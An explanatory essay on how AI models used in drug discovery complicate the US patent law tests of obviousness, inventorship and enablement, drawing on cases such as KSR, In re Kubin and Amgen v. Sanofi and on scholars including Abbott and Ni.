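# How AI Contributions to Invention Strain Patent Law's Skilled-Person Standard

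## The skilled person, obviousness and inventorship in patent law

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Patent offices grant patents only for inventions that are new, useful and not obvious. Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks a particular protein. She gives an AI model the protein's structure, the model proposes several thousand molecules, she makes twenty of them, and one works. If she applies for a patent on that molecule, her application raises the questions of whether the molecule was obvious and who invented it.

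To decide whether a chemist's molecule is obvious, examiners and judges ask whether a worker of ordinary skill in her field, known as the skilled person, would have found it obvious. To decide who invented it, they ask who conceived the idea. If ordinary chemists come to use AI models, examiners and judges may need to assume that the skilled person uses one too. If a model supplies the idea for the molecule, the chemist may have little claim to be its inventor.

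*The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026), a study of AI and US drug patents, describes models that design new molecular structures and predict how strongly and selectively those structures will act. Drug companies usually file for a patent once they have a new active compound, often before testing it in animals. The patent office therefore judges the molecule at an early stage of the work, where, according to Ni, AI has substantially reduced the need for human effort.

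### The bargain behind a patent

American patents rest on a clause of the Constitution that allows Congress to give inventors exclusive rights for limited times to promote progress in the "useful arts". In *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court read that clause as both granting and limiting Congress's power. The Court drew on the views of Thomas Jefferson, who helped run the first American patent board and disliked monopolies. Jefferson thought that inventors had no natural right to own their ideas. He saw a patent as a temporary monopoly that society offers to encourage people to bring out new knowledge, and he thought society should not grant one for small details or obvious improvements.

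A patent burdens the public mainly by raising prices and restricting what people may do until it expires. That is a fair exchange for an invention that nobody would otherwise have made or published, but a poor one for something that was coming anyway. In *Obvious to Whom?*, Rebecca Eisenberg (2004), a patent scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that patents on routine advances restrict competition for no gain and push rival firms to race to patent whatever comes easily to their own engineers, for fear that someone else will patent it first.

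Obviousness is a rule of thumb for identifying inventions that would have appeared soon without a patent. If ordinary practitioners would have found an invention obvious, one of them would probably have produced it soon anyway. The rule is rough because it considers technical difficulty but not money. Eisenberg notes the objection that research costs may deter firms from making even a technically obvious invention. For drugs, Ni cites estimates of between $314 million and $4.46 billion to develop a new one, and finding the molecule is only the first step.

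### The obviousness test, step by step

Courts applied a skilled-person standard before Congress put one in the statute. In 1851, in *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood*, the Supreme Court invalidated a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because changing the material took no more skill than that of an "ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business". Courts spent the next century arguing over what counted as "invention", a word nobody managed to define, until Congress made obviousness the test in the Patent Act of 1952.

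Section 103 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, headed *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*, denies a patent if, given the differences between the invention and the prior art, "the claimed invention as a whole would have been obvious" to the skilled person before the filing date. Prior art means, roughly, everything publicly available before that date, including patents, papers and products on sale. Because the test covers the invention "as a whole", an examiner cannot reject it merely by finding each of its parts in a different document. A 2011 amendment changed the date for judging obviousness from the time of invention to the filing of the application. Under either version, what became easy afterwards does not count against the applicant.

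*Graham* turned this sentence into a procedure. An examiner or judge

1. works out what the prior art contains,
2. identifies the differences between the prior art and the invention,
3. settles the level of ordinary skill in the field, and
4. decides, against that background, whether the invention was obvious.

For the chemist's molecule, the prior art would include every published compound known to act on her protein. The difference might be one unusual ring of atoms. The molecule is obvious if an ordinary medicinal chemist would have thought to put that ring there and expected it to work. The three inquiries are questions of fact, but the final judgment is a question of law, so appeal judges are free to reach their own answer.

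Because obviousness is hard to judge, the U.S. Supreme Court in *Graham* also allowed evidence from outside the technology, called secondary considerations, such as strong sales, a long-standing need for a solution, or others' failed attempts. The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) add unexpected results, such as a molecule that performs far better than its near relatives. Examiners decide case by case how much weight to give this evidence.

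### How much skill is ordinary?

For the third inquiry, courts and examiners can use the factors listed in *In re GPAC Inc* (1995), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases. The factors are the type of problems that come up in the field, the solutions already in the prior art, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of people actively working in the field. Not every factor has to be present in a given case, and one may outweigh the rest. None of the five explicitly covers the tools that people in the field use, although courts and examiners could consider tools indirectly through the speed of innovation and the sophistication of the technology.

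In practice, tribunals tend to define the skilled person by education and work experience. In one drug dispute that Ni reports, the patent office's appeal board accepted a doctorate in chemistry or a related subject with two years of work in drug development, a master's degree with five years, or a bachelor's degree with seven. The skilled person can also be a team. In another drug case, a federal trial court described one with a specialist in neurology and a pharmacologist.

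Defining the skilled person by education and experience leaves open how much imagination that person has. The leading answer comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), a case about accelerator pedals. Teleflex controlled a patent on a pedal whose position drivers could adjust, with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed pivot. KSR, a rival parts maker, added a sensor to its own adjustable pedal, and Teleflex sued. An earlier patent, Asano, already disclosed an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and sensors were on the market. The trial judge defined a person of ordinary skill as someone with a mechanical engineering degree, or equivalent industry experience, who was also familiar with pedal systems. He held the patent obvious.

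The Federal Circuit reversed. It required a specific teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the earlier pieces, and it thought a designer would have passed over Asano because Asano had set out to solve a different problem. The Supreme Court rejected that approach as too rigid and instead considered how a designer would have reasoned. One earlier patent taught that the sensor belongs on the pedal assembly, not in the engine. Another taught that it should sit on a part that doesn't move, and a known pedal had chafed wires because its sensor was in the footpad. The most obvious part that doesn't move is the pivot. Because the skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", an engineer could make those inferences without finding them written down anywhere.

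*KSR* also revived the "obvious to try" argument, which the Federal Circuit had shut out. The argument requires a design need or market pressure to solve a problem, and "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions" within the skilled person's technical grasp. If trying them leads to the anticipated success, the result is probably the product of ordinary skill, and the fact that it was obvious to try might show that it was obvious. A chemist choosing among ten familiar salts of a known drug comes close to meeting these conditions, while one searching all possible molecules for a wholly new structure is far from meeting them, at least without a model to narrow the field.

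### A well-read worker of middling ability

The skilled person is a rather strange figure who knows all the relevant prior art but has only ordinary ability. The law presumes that this person knows even obscure patents that no real chemist has opened. Relevant art includes anything in the same field, as well as work from other fields if it is reasonably pertinent to the problem. In 1966, an American court pictured an inventor working in his shop with all the prior art references hanging on the walls around him. On ability, Ni recounts that the Federal Circuit has said the measure is not a judge, a layman, an expert in some remote field or a genius in the field at hand. The presumed knowledge also excludes a company's confidential database, which is not prior art however much the company's own chemists or models have learned from it.

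The upper limit of ordinary skill is harder to define. Giles Rich, an influential patent judge who had helped draft the 1952 Act, wrote in 1985 that the skilled person follows conventional wisdom and "is not one who undertakes to innovate", whether by patient research or by extraordinary insight. Eisenberg finds this circular, because the statute defines patentable invention as what exceeds ordinary skill, and Rich defined ordinary skill as what falls short of patentable invention. She also warns that if judges exclude everyone who gets patents when they estimate ordinary skill, they will set the bar lower as a field becomes more inventive.

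*KSR*, decided three years later, answers much of that criticism. The skilled person it describes is not a plodder, but someone who makes creative inferences and fits several patents together like pieces of a puzzle. However, the Court set no upper limit on ordinary creativity, and Ni concludes that the limit is still unclear. That uncertainty matters a great deal when a machine makes the inferences.

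Evidence is also a problem because the skilled person is hypothetical and cannot testify. Examiners therefore rely on documents, which Eisenberg argues understate what practitioners know. Much of a chemist's skill is tacit, including judgment, laboratory habits and a sense of which reactions will go wrong. A decision-maker without that knowledge may mistake a routine step for a clever one and set the bar for patentability too low. Hindsight bias has the opposite effect, since almost anything can look obvious once someone has explained it. In *KSR*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that danger but refused to treat it as a reason to exclude common sense.

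The standard also rises as a field advances, a principle settled long before AI became a concern. In 1966, the U.S. Supreme Court answered complaints that it had raised the bar by saying that its test had stayed the same while technology had advanced, and that applicants had to take this into account. The builder of a better mousetrap now "has a long path to tread before reaching the Patent Office". *KSR* makes the same point near its end, describing each advance, once shared, as the threshold from which the next one starts. The level of ordinary skill is therefore meant to rise, but it is harder to decide how far and how fast.

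European law also tests for obviousness. Article 56 of the European Patent Convention, the treaty under which the European Patent Office grants patents, requires an "inventive step", which an invention has if the skilled person would not have found it obvious in light of the prior art. Examiners usually start from the closest earlier document, state the technical problem that the invention solves by comparison with it, and ask whether the skilled person would have arrived at the solution, which is harder to show than that the person could have. European practice credits the skilled person with the normal means for routine work and experiments in the field but with no inventive ability, which on paper makes that person less creative than the American equivalent after *KSR*.

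### How an invention came about

The second sentence of Section 103 bears directly on the chemist: "Patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made." Congress added it in 1952 (the original wording was "negatived") in response to a phrase in *Cuno v. Automatic Devices* (1941), where the Supreme Court wrote that a new device must reveal "the flash of creative genius". Some lower courts and commentators took this as a rule about the inventor's state of mind, under which years of trial and error might not earn a patent. According to the official note printed with the section in the U.S. Code, it is immaterial whether an invention came from "long toil and experimentation" or from "a flash of genius".

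In *Graham*, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Congress had meant the last sentence of § 103 to abolish the "flash of creative genius" test, but said there had never been such a test. The phrase was a "rhetorical embellishment", and it referred to the device rather than the inventor. Either way, an examiner cannot reject a chemist's application merely because a model did her searching in an afternoon. But that sentence of § 103 concerns how the actual inventor worked. What the skilled person could have done, and with which tools, is a separate question under the sentence before it.

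### Who invented it, and what the application must teach

Inventorship in US law depends on conception, which happens when an inventor forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. People who share in the conception are joint inventors. Inventors must be human, and someone who only carries out another person's instructions does not qualify, however skilled the work.

Obviousness depends on what a hypothetical person of ordinary skill would have found obvious, not on what was obvious to the patentee, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *KSR*. Conception concerns the people who actually made the invention. The same AI model can therefore complicate both questions, as a tool the hypothetical chemist might be assumed to have and as a contributor to the real chemist's work. Either problem can arise without the other. A molecule might be far beyond what ordinary chemists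 could find with any tool, yet have no human inventor because the whole idea came from the model. Or a chemist might plainly have conceived the molecule herself, but the examiner might decide that any colleague would have conceived it too.

Patent law also uses the skilled person to judge whether an applicant has disclosed enough. Under section 112 of the Patent Act, an applicant must describe the invention well enough for the skilled person to make and use it without undue experimentation, a duty called enablement. The inventor gives this description in exchange for the patent. It lets competitors use the invention when the patent expires, and improve on it or design around it before then. The law professors Dan Burk and Mark Lemley explain in *Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?* (2001) that, because obviousness and enablement are judged by the same imaginary worker, the more skill a field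 has, the less an applicant has to disclose, but the harder it is to show that the invention was not obvious.

Burk and Lemley found courts setting the level of skill high in one field and low in another. In software cases, the Federal Circuit treated programmers as so able that turning a described function into code was "a mere clerical function", and it asked applicants for hardly any detail. In biotechnology, it treated researchers as knowing little, so it demanded full disclosure and readily found inventions non-obvious. Burk and Lemley thought the court had misjudged both fields because it still relied on descriptions from older cases. Their evidence comes from two industries a quarter of a century ago, but a court could easily make the same mistake with AI if it applies an idea of ordinary skill formed a decade earlier. If the skilled person is assumed to have a good model, the chemist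 would need to disclose less in her application, but it would be harder for her to show that her molecule was non-obvious.

### AI-assisted and AI-generated inventions

An AI-assisted invention is one that a human made using AI, for anything from searching the literature to ranking candidate molecules. In an AI-generated invention, the inventive idea came from an AI system, and no human contributed anything that would count as inventorship. The distinction depends on the human contribution, not the amount of computing. If a chemist worked out which part of a protein to block and what shape of molecule might do it, then used a model to refine her idea, she has an AI-assisted invention. If she typed in the protein's name and took the first molecule on the list, she may have an AI-generated one, even though she ran the test.

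Patents on AI systems are different because the AI is itself the invention. If the company that built the chemist's model patents a new way of training it, the examiner compares that method with earlier ones and asks whether it would have been obvious to an ordinary machine-learning engineer, who may have worked without AI tools.

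## Legal arguments for and against a higher bar

The argument that better tools should make patents harder to get is older than today's AI models. Ryan Whalen's *Second-Order Obviousness* (2015) argued that information and communication technologies make inventions more obvious. According to Ni, Whalen thought courts often overlook inventors' tools, and he wanted judges' instructions to account for them explicitly. Ryan Abbott's *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) extended the argument to AI. Abbott expects AI to keep raising the bar until, at the logical extreme, no invention can clear it.

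### From better tools to the end of patents

Abbott's argument has five steps, and a reader can accept the early ones without the later ones.

1. The skilled person represents the average worker in a field.
2. Software already makes average workers better informed and more creative, so the skilled person should have that software too.
3. Software will increasingly make inventions by itself, and in some fields this will become the normal way to do research.
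4. When that happens, the skilled person should become an inventing machine, or a person using one. Otherwise patent offices will grant patents for routine work.
5. Machines will keep improving, perhaps without limit, so eventually every invention may be obvious to the machines in common use.

The idea that the skilled person represents the average worker is only partly settled law. Durie and Lemley (2008), in *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions*, read *KSR* as an attempt to make obviousness less of a legal construct and more a question of fact about what the skilled person would probably have thought to do. On that reading, the standard accounts for AI tools as soon as ordinary researchers use them, without any change in the law. But the skilled person has never been simply an average of real people. In *Kimberly-Clark v. Johnson & Johnson* (1984), which Abbott quotes,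 the Federal Circuit said that courts use an imaginary worker, and noted that real inventors range from "ignorant geniuses to Nobel laureates". A judge who emphasizes that the skilled person is imaginary has more freedom to exclude AI tools from the standard.

Few people dispute that software helps inventors. Abbott gives the example of someone who designs a battery with a computer that searches for information, does the calculations and simulates new designs. In *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI* (2024), Haque, Rose and DeSetto expect that as models like GPT-4 become ubiquitous, the solutions they generate will be less innovative.

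Abbott predicts that AI will move from helping inventors to inventing, and he distinguishes between the two. He reports IBM's claim that its Watson system could interpret a patient's genome and prepare a treatment report in ten minutes, a task that took a team of experts about 160 hours. He doesn't call that inventive, because Watson was matching known mutations to known treatments. It might have been inventive if Watson had worked out from unpublished patient data that a drug acts on a mutation in a way nobody had recognized. For the timing of this shift, Abbott relied partly on a 2013 survey of AI experts, now thirteen years old, in which the median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040.

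If AI comes to make most of the inventions in a field, the case for raising the standard is strong. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court warned against patents on "advances that would occur in the ordinary course without real innovation", and a molecule that any firm's software would produce on request fits that description. One objection is that a skilled person who invents is a little odd, since courts have usually described this person as someone who doesn't. Abbott answers that once inventing machines are common, what they produce is by definition no longer inventive. This resembles the circular definition that Eisenberg criticized in Judge Rich's account of ordinary skill, but it also restates the old rule that the bar moves with the field.

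The last step is the weakest. Machines could keep improving without making everything obvious, because the standard is the ordinary machine, not the best one. Abbott himself says an inventor could still earn a patent with an unusual insight, a machine that outperforms the standard ones, or data that other people lack. Those routes would close only if ordinary machines caught up with the best and private data stopped mattering. *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) ties the claim to superintelligent AI, to which Abbott says everything will be obvious. That may be true, but everything would be obvious in law only if the law also treated such a system as the ordinary worker.

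Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, describes the same danger as much closer. He has an engineer and a patent attorney argue about it. The engineer worries that AI will be able to invent everything, and that the law will assume the skilled person has the same AI, so whatever it invents will be obvious. The result would be a world where "everything is invented, but nothing is patentable". Perritt adds that letting AI count as an inventor wouldn't help, because the inventions would still be obvious.

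Perritt doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He thinks AI can imitate methodical experiments in the style of Thomas Edison but not flashes of insight in the style of Nikola Tesla. An exception for flashes of insight looks shaky, because it depends on a limit of AI that may not hold and fits poorly with the rule in § 103 that how an invention was made cannot defeat a patent. If a year of experiments can't count against an inventor, it is hard to see why a sudden idea should count in her favor. Perritt could reply that the test is whether systematic work could predictably have reached the same result. But then the flash of insight is irrelevant, and an examiner must still estimate what a skilled person with AI could have found.

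### Knowledge, skill and creativity

AI could raise the bar by widening what the skilled person knows, by improving what that person can do, or by adding to ordinary creativity.

Better knowledge of the field itself should make no legal difference, because the skilled person already knows all the relevant prior art. According to Ni, John Villasenor takes roughly this view in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* (2024). On this account, AI is a powerful aid for finding prior art, which brings real inventors closer to the legal ideal without changing it.

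The range of relevant prior art could grow, though. Courts exclude work from distant fields because, as an American court explained in *In re Wood* (1979), no inventor could know every teaching in every art. Abbott points out that a machine isn't limited in this way. Work in medicine, physics or even cooking might help solve a problem in electrical engineering, so he would eventually drop the restriction altogether.

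Abbott illustrates the effect with *Mobil Oil v. Amoco* (1991), a dispute about zeolites, compounds that oil refiners use as catalysts. The trial court found that the skilled person had at least a master's degree in chemistry or chemical engineering, or the equivalent, and two or three years of experience. Abbott imagines giving this person a system that holds details of every catalyst in every field of science and can test a proposed design and variations on it. If the new catalyst was a minor variation on one already used to make ammonia, it might now be obvious, even though the earlier catalyst came from outside the petroleum industry.

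Giving the skilled person more prior art to read does not by itself make an invention obvious. An examiner must also explain why that person would have combined two documents and expected the combination to work. Perritt thinks AI will make those reasons easier to state. That is probably right, but a model that has just read the patent application can produce a reason for almost any combination, and the reason may sound convincing while reflecting only hindsight bias.

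Greater skill matters more for the chemist who wants a molecule to block a protein. Abbott's example is modeling how proteins fold, which once took inventive skill and may become routine with AI. Ni argues that running an AI model can count as one of the laboratory techniques that courts already expect drug researchers to know. The Federal Circuit accepted the general principle in *Enzo Biochem v. Calgene* (1999), recognizing that something unpredictable at one time may become predictable later. The practical effect is less certain. Abbott notes that few cases include explicit findings about how skilled the skilled person is, and without such a finding a judge can't easily raise the level.

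Ordinary creativity is the most open-ended route. After *KSR*, the skilled person can use familiar things beyond their original purposes, and in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025) the Federal Circuit applied that idea to machine learning. Ni suggests that in drug research this might mean adjusting a known model or running it on different data. AI also stretches the "obvious to try" argument, which requires a finite number of identified, predictable solutions. The patent attorneys Susan Tull and Paula Miller, whom Ni quotes, argued in 2018 that AI might make an invention obvious even when the number of solutions "is beyond that of human calculation". A million candidates is still a finite number, but it is less clear whether a model has identified them and whether their behavior is predictable.

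### Finding a molecule and finding *the* molecule

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the question an examiner asks. Suppose that 1 molecule in 10,000 binds to the chemist's protein, and that an ordinary chemist without AI tests 200 molecules at random. Each has a 99.99% chance of failing, so the chance that all 200 fail is 0.9999^200, or about 98%. The chemist therefore has about a 2% chance of finding at least one binder.

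If the chemist instead uses a model whose suggestions bind 1 time in 10, the chance that 20 suggestions all fail is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. Testing 20 suggestions therefore finds at least one binder about 88% of the time, which makes a project that was once unlikely to succeed close to routine.

The calculation so far gives the chance of finding any molecule that binds, but a patent on a molecule covers a particular structure. Suppose there are 1,000 binders, the model is equally likely to suggest any of them, and the patent claims one. Each suggestion has a 1 in 10 chance of binding and, if it binds, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the claimed molecule, or 1 in 10,000 overall. So 20 tests would find the claimed molecule about 0.2% of the time.

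| Illustrative search | Chance of finding some binder | Chance of finding the claimed binder |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random molecules | about 2% | about 0.002% |
| 20 AI suggestions | about 88% | about 0.2% |

In this case, AI makes the claimed molecule a hundred times easier to find, but another chemist using the same model would probably still miss it. She would need to test about 7,000 of the model's suggestions to have an even chance of finding the molecule.

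The result depends heavily on the assumption that every binder is equally likely, but a model may suggest some structures much more often than others. If the claimed molecule made up 1 in 20 of the binders the model suggested, 20 tests would find it about 10% of the time, fifty times as often as before. If it came near the top of the list on every run, most chemists using the model would find it on the first day.

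### Which chance does the law care about?

The wording of § 103 favors the smaller number, because the test is whether the *claimed* invention would have been obvious. Courts often treat new compounds the same way. In *Daiichi Sankyo v. Matrix* (2010), which Abbott cites, the Federal Circuit looked for a reason to select a particular known compound and modify it into the claimed one, with a reasonable expectation of similar or better properties. If a model might have suggested any of 1,000 binders, it gives a skilled person no particular reason to make the claimed one.

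The obviousness test exists to refuse patents on what was coming anyway, which favors using the larger number. With an 88% chance of success, other chemists would soon have found a binder too, and if all 1,000 work equally well, the public has no special need for the one in the patent. The claimed molecule was improbable only because so many others could have been found instead. European law deals with this more directly. In *AgrEvo* (1995), an appeal board of the European Patent Office held that an arbitrary choice of compounds, with no technical effect to justify it, involves no inventive step.

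Scholars have proposed defining obviousness by probability, but that doesn't settle which probability to use. Abbott summarizes two such proposals. In 1992, Robert Merges argued for patents on inventions that looked unlikely to succeed beforehand. This seems to mean the chance that the whole project works, which AI has raised from 2% to 88%. In *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008), Gregory Mandel would ask how probable the invention was for a skilled person working on the problem it solves. That could mean the 88% or the 0.2%, depending on whether "the invention" is a solution to the problem or one exact structure. Mandel also complains that the law has never fixed how much innovation it requires or the level of ordinary skill to measure it against. Even if a court chose the right probability, it would still have to decide whether 10% is high enough to make a molecule obvious.

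Surprising results could separate the two questions. If one of the 1,000 binders turned out to be far safer than the rest, it would no longer be an arbitrary pick. But Mark Lemley, whose 2017 article Ni discusses, argues that when ordinary scientists already had reason to try something and rightly expected it to work, even a very surprising result shouldn't make it patentable.

The breadth of the claim may matter more than any of these factors, because a claim fails if anything it covers would have been obvious. Suppose the chemist claims a family of 100 of the binders instead of one. At least one of twenty AI suggestions would fall within that claim about 18% of the time. If she claims every molecule that binds, the chance rises to 88%. Assuming that the skilled person uses AI therefore seriously threatens broad claims and claims to molecules that common models tend to suggest, but it poses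 a much smaller threat to a narrow claim on a structure that few models would produce.

### Are the tools ordinary?

Villasenor objects that the law shouldn't define ordinary skill by cutting-edge tools that are often too expensive for all but a small group of inventors. Ni replies that limited adoption is no reason to exclude AI altogether, and cites *Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007), where the Federal Circuit said a technique can arguably be routine even if it takes "extensive time, money, and effort".

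That case answers only half of the objection, because a tool's cost doesn't determine how common it is. An instrument that every drug laboratory owns is ordinary even if it is very expensive, but a free program that only three people know how to use is not. Villasenor is right about tools that few researchers have. His objection gets weaker as tools spread, however, and they may spread quickly, because software costs almost nothing to copy while, as Abbott notes, training a new researcher costs a great deal. The strength of the objection also varies by field. A model might be an ordinary tool for designing molecules years before it is one for designing gearboxes, so a single answer for all of patent law would be wrong for some fields.

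Another reply is to accept AI as the skilled person's tool but not as the skilled person. Kahwaji (2025), in *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System*, a study of UK, EU and US law, finds that AI tools affect the prior art, the skilled person and that person's general knowledge, but rejects replacing the human with a machine as disproportionate and inappropriate. Kahwaji does not fully defend the present bar, though, and suggests that a stringent standard, with patents only for significant inventions, might serve the public better. Abbott himself says the result would be the same whether the skilled person is a human using an inventing machine or the machine alone. He prefers the machine because it makes clear which of them is inventing.

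Human involvement still makes some difference, because someone has to choose the problem, supply the data and decide which suggestions are worth making. Abbott accepts that these steps can take significant skill. In the molecule example, the model's success rate of 1 in 10 applies only after someone has picked the protein and worked out where a drug should attach. If that work required the ingenuity, an ordinary chemist with the same model might never have given it the right problem.

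A more technical objection is that there may be no "ordinary model" to give the skilled person. Ni explains that a drug-design model's behavior depends on its structure, settings and training data, and that small changes to any of these can have large effects. The same model can also give different answers to the same request. Ni argues that even full disclosure of every model wouldn't reveal how good the average one is, citing Tim Dornis, who raised the problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation* (2020).

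The randomness of a model's suggestions doesn't by itself rule out a higher bar. The 88% figure already treats each suggestion as a matter of chance, and an expert could run a model a hundred times and count how often it succeeds. Disagreement about which model to run is a more serious problem. If another widely used model's suggestions bind 1 time in 50, testing 20 of them finds a binder only about 33% of the time, and each side in a lawsuit will have an expert who prefers a different model. Courts handle variation among human chemists by describing a typical education and work history, but nobody has an equally simple description of a typical model. This makes a higher bar hard to apply fairly, which is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the bar should stay where it is.

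### How the bar could fall

Ni thinks AI could make patents too easy to get, at least for drugs, whereas most of these writers assume it threatens to make them too hard to get. Drug companies keep their best data and models confidential, so the skilled person works with public models and data while the real inventor works with better ones. A result that was routine inside the company can therefore look surprising from outside, which counts in favor of a patent.

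Suppose that public models produce a binder 1 time in 1,000, while a company's private model produces one 1 time in 10. With 20 suggestions each, the company has about an 88% chance of finding at least one binder, while the skilled person using public models has about a 2% chance. The company's success would therefore look unexpected to an examiner. Ni attributes this kind of unexpectedness to the gap between the two sets of tools, not to the difficulty of the work, and warns that applicants could get more patents than they deserve, to the public's detriment.

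In this scenario, the legal test stays the same and the bar falls only relative to what companies can do. That is a problem only if the invention would have come along anyway. If one company spent years running experiments to build its dataset, and nobody else could have found the molecule soon, a patent looks like a fair exchange. But if ten companies hold similar private datasets, any of them might have found it within months, and the patent rewards whoever filed first. Ni's argument is strongest in the second case, where a whole industry has moved ahead of the public record.

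Abbott also considered private data, imagining a health insurer that lets Watson search the records of millions of members for new uses of old drugs. Machines without access to those records couldn't repeat the analysis, and Abbott thought it reasonable for patents to encourage companies to gather and study new data. He expected private data to matter less over time, as machines improve and need less of it. Ni doubts this will happen in drug research, which draws on many kinds of data from many stages of development.

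Existing law may offer a way around the problem. Confidential data can't be prior art, but the level of ordinary skill is a separate question about what people in the field can do. If experts testified that every large drug company has a private model of roughly the same ability, a court might treat that ability as ordinary without knowing how any one model works. Ni would probably answer that no one could measure that ability reliably, since companies have little reason to reveal how good their models are.

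### Which model existed at the filing date?

An examiner usually studies an application long after its filing date, and a court may not see the patent for another decade. This delay is awkward but manageable when the skilled person is human, because textbooks and journals carry dates and a chemist's training changes slowly, but AI models change much faster.

Suppose the chemist files in March, when 1 in 100 suggestions from the usual models binds, and by August a new model has reached 1 in 10. Twenty suggestions would have included at least one binder about 18% of the time in March and 88% in August. Only the March figure is relevant. An examiner who has spent the past year watching the newer model succeed may struggle to believe how poor the older ones were. Ni expects this kind of hindsight bias when a breakthrough has occurred since the filing date.

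Examiners can't solve the problem by giving the task to a current model, which may have been trained on the patent application itself or on later papers. They would need the old version, which its owner may have changed or withdrawn. Haque and colleagues suggest that the patent office could keep its own models, indexed by month, year or even day. An archive would show what a model could do on a given date, but not whether ordinary chemists were using it. A model released the night before the chemist filed was available in some sense, but it was hardly part of anyone's ordinary skill.

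### A more able skilled person needs less explanation

Enablement depends on the same skilled person, so a higher bar for obviousness would also let applicants disclose less. According to Ni's summary, Shuang Liu argues in a 2022 article, *A Helper for Patenting the "Unpredictable"*, that AI tools can support broader claims on whole families of molecules, because the experiments needed to make and use the molecules become less burdensome.

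The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected broad claims of this type in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had claimed a whole class of antibodies by their function: attaching to particular spots on a protein called PCSK9 and stopping it from interfering with the removal of cholesterol. The application gave the structures of 26 antibodies, but the claims covered possibly millions. To find the others, a scientist would have to make new candidates or alter the known antibodies, then test the results. The Court held that this required too much trial and error, and that the more an applicant claims, the more the application must enable. It allowed for a reasonable amount of experimentation and didn't require instructions for making every antibody.

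AI could change how much experimentation is reasonable. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a chemist needs 10,000 tests on average to find one binder, but if AI raises the rate to 1 in 10, she needs only ten. An application that would leave chemists without AI with a research project might therefore give chemists with AI adequate instructions. Even so, finding all 1,000 binders would take at least 10,000 tests on average, so better tools wouldn't automatically enable a claim to them all.

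An applicant who relies on the skilled person's AI to defend a broad claim risks showing that the claim is obvious. If any chemist with a model can easily find more binders, perhaps any chemist could have found some before the application existed. But a claim can be enabled without being obvious, because the skilled person is assumed to have read the application for enablement but not for obviousness. Suppose the chemist discovered an unknown pocket on her protein where a drug could attach. Once other chemists know about the pocket, their models might find molecules that fit it in an afternoon, but without her application they wouldn't have known where to look. Her claim could then be both well enabled and non-obvious. If she contributed only a list of molecules from a common model, the AI that helps her enable the claim also helps make it obvious.

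Ni worries that companies could use AI to extend their drug patents to minor variations. US law allows an applicant to file a "continuation", a later application that adds new claims while keeping the filing date of an earlier one. A company with a patent on one drug could use AI to search through similar molecules, claim them in a continuation, and argue that its original application already covered them. If courts let AI fill the gaps in that application but judge obviousness as if chemists had no AI, the company could use the new patents to block cheaper rivals. Ni sees this as a reason to account for AI in the obviousness test. Enablement also has to be judged as of the original filing date, because a model that appeared later can't make up for what the application left out.

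## Court rulings on what tools the skilled person has

Chemists had powerful research tools before AI models, and courts have had to decide how those tools affect obviousness. Gene cloning is the closest precedent. A standard laboratory manual gave detailed instructions for it by 1989, but the Federal Circuit did not accept until 2009 that the technique could make a gene obvious.

### When isolating a gene became ordinary work

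In *In re Deuel* (1995), the Federal Circuit upheld claims to DNA molecules even though earlier documents disclosed part of the protein those molecules encode and a way to clone genes. The court called a general cloning method "essentially irrelevant" to whether the specific molecules would have been obvious. Under that rule, a newly isolated gene stayed patentable however good cloning tools became, unless the prior art pointed to that particular DNA.

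The same court reached the opposite result in *In re Kubin* (2009). Marek Kubin and Raymond Goodwin had isolated the human gene for NAIL, a protein on the surface of natural killer cells, and applied for a patent on DNA encoding part of that protein. An earlier patent, Valiante, already described the protein under another name, along with an antibody that recognizes it and a five-step protocol for isolating its gene. Valiante also referred readers to the 1989 cloning manual by Joseph Sambrook and colleagues. Neither document gave the gene's sequence.

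The Federal Circuit held that the DNA was obvious. The protein's role in the immune system gave researchers a reason to look for the gene, and Valiante described how to find it. The court pointed to "the well-known and reliable nature of the cloning and sequencing techniques" as grounds for expecting success. Kubin and Goodwin's own application also said that scientists could obtain the DNA by "standard biochemical methods" and cited the Sambrook manual. The court wouldn't let them rely on the manual to explain their invention and then dismiss it when arguing that the DNA wasn't obvious.

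Both cloning techniques and the law changed between 1995 and 2009. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court had rejected *Deuel*'s treatment of "obvious to try", as the Federal Circuit acknowledged in *Kubin*. We therefore can't tell from *Kubin* how much of the shift came from better tools and how much from new law, but the case did settle that the available tools matter when judging obviousness. *Research Discoveries after Kubin* (Vensko and Ferguson, 2010) explains that a general method of isolating DNA is now relevant to whether the DNA itself would have been obvious. The Federal Circuit also refused to exempt biotechnology from *KSR* as an "unpredictable" field, and a drug company would have trouble winning that exemption for molecular design.

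The Federal Circuit kept two limits on "obvious to try" from its 1988 decision in *In re O'Farrell*. An invention isn't obvious if finding it meant trying numerous possibilities with no indication of which would work, which the court compared to throwing darts at a board. It also isn't obvious if the prior art offered only a promising new approach and general guidance. Before AI, the chemist looking for a molecule to block her protein was in the first situation. A good model gives her a much better indication of which molecules might work, but a model that has only shown promise in drug design generally would still fall under the second limit.

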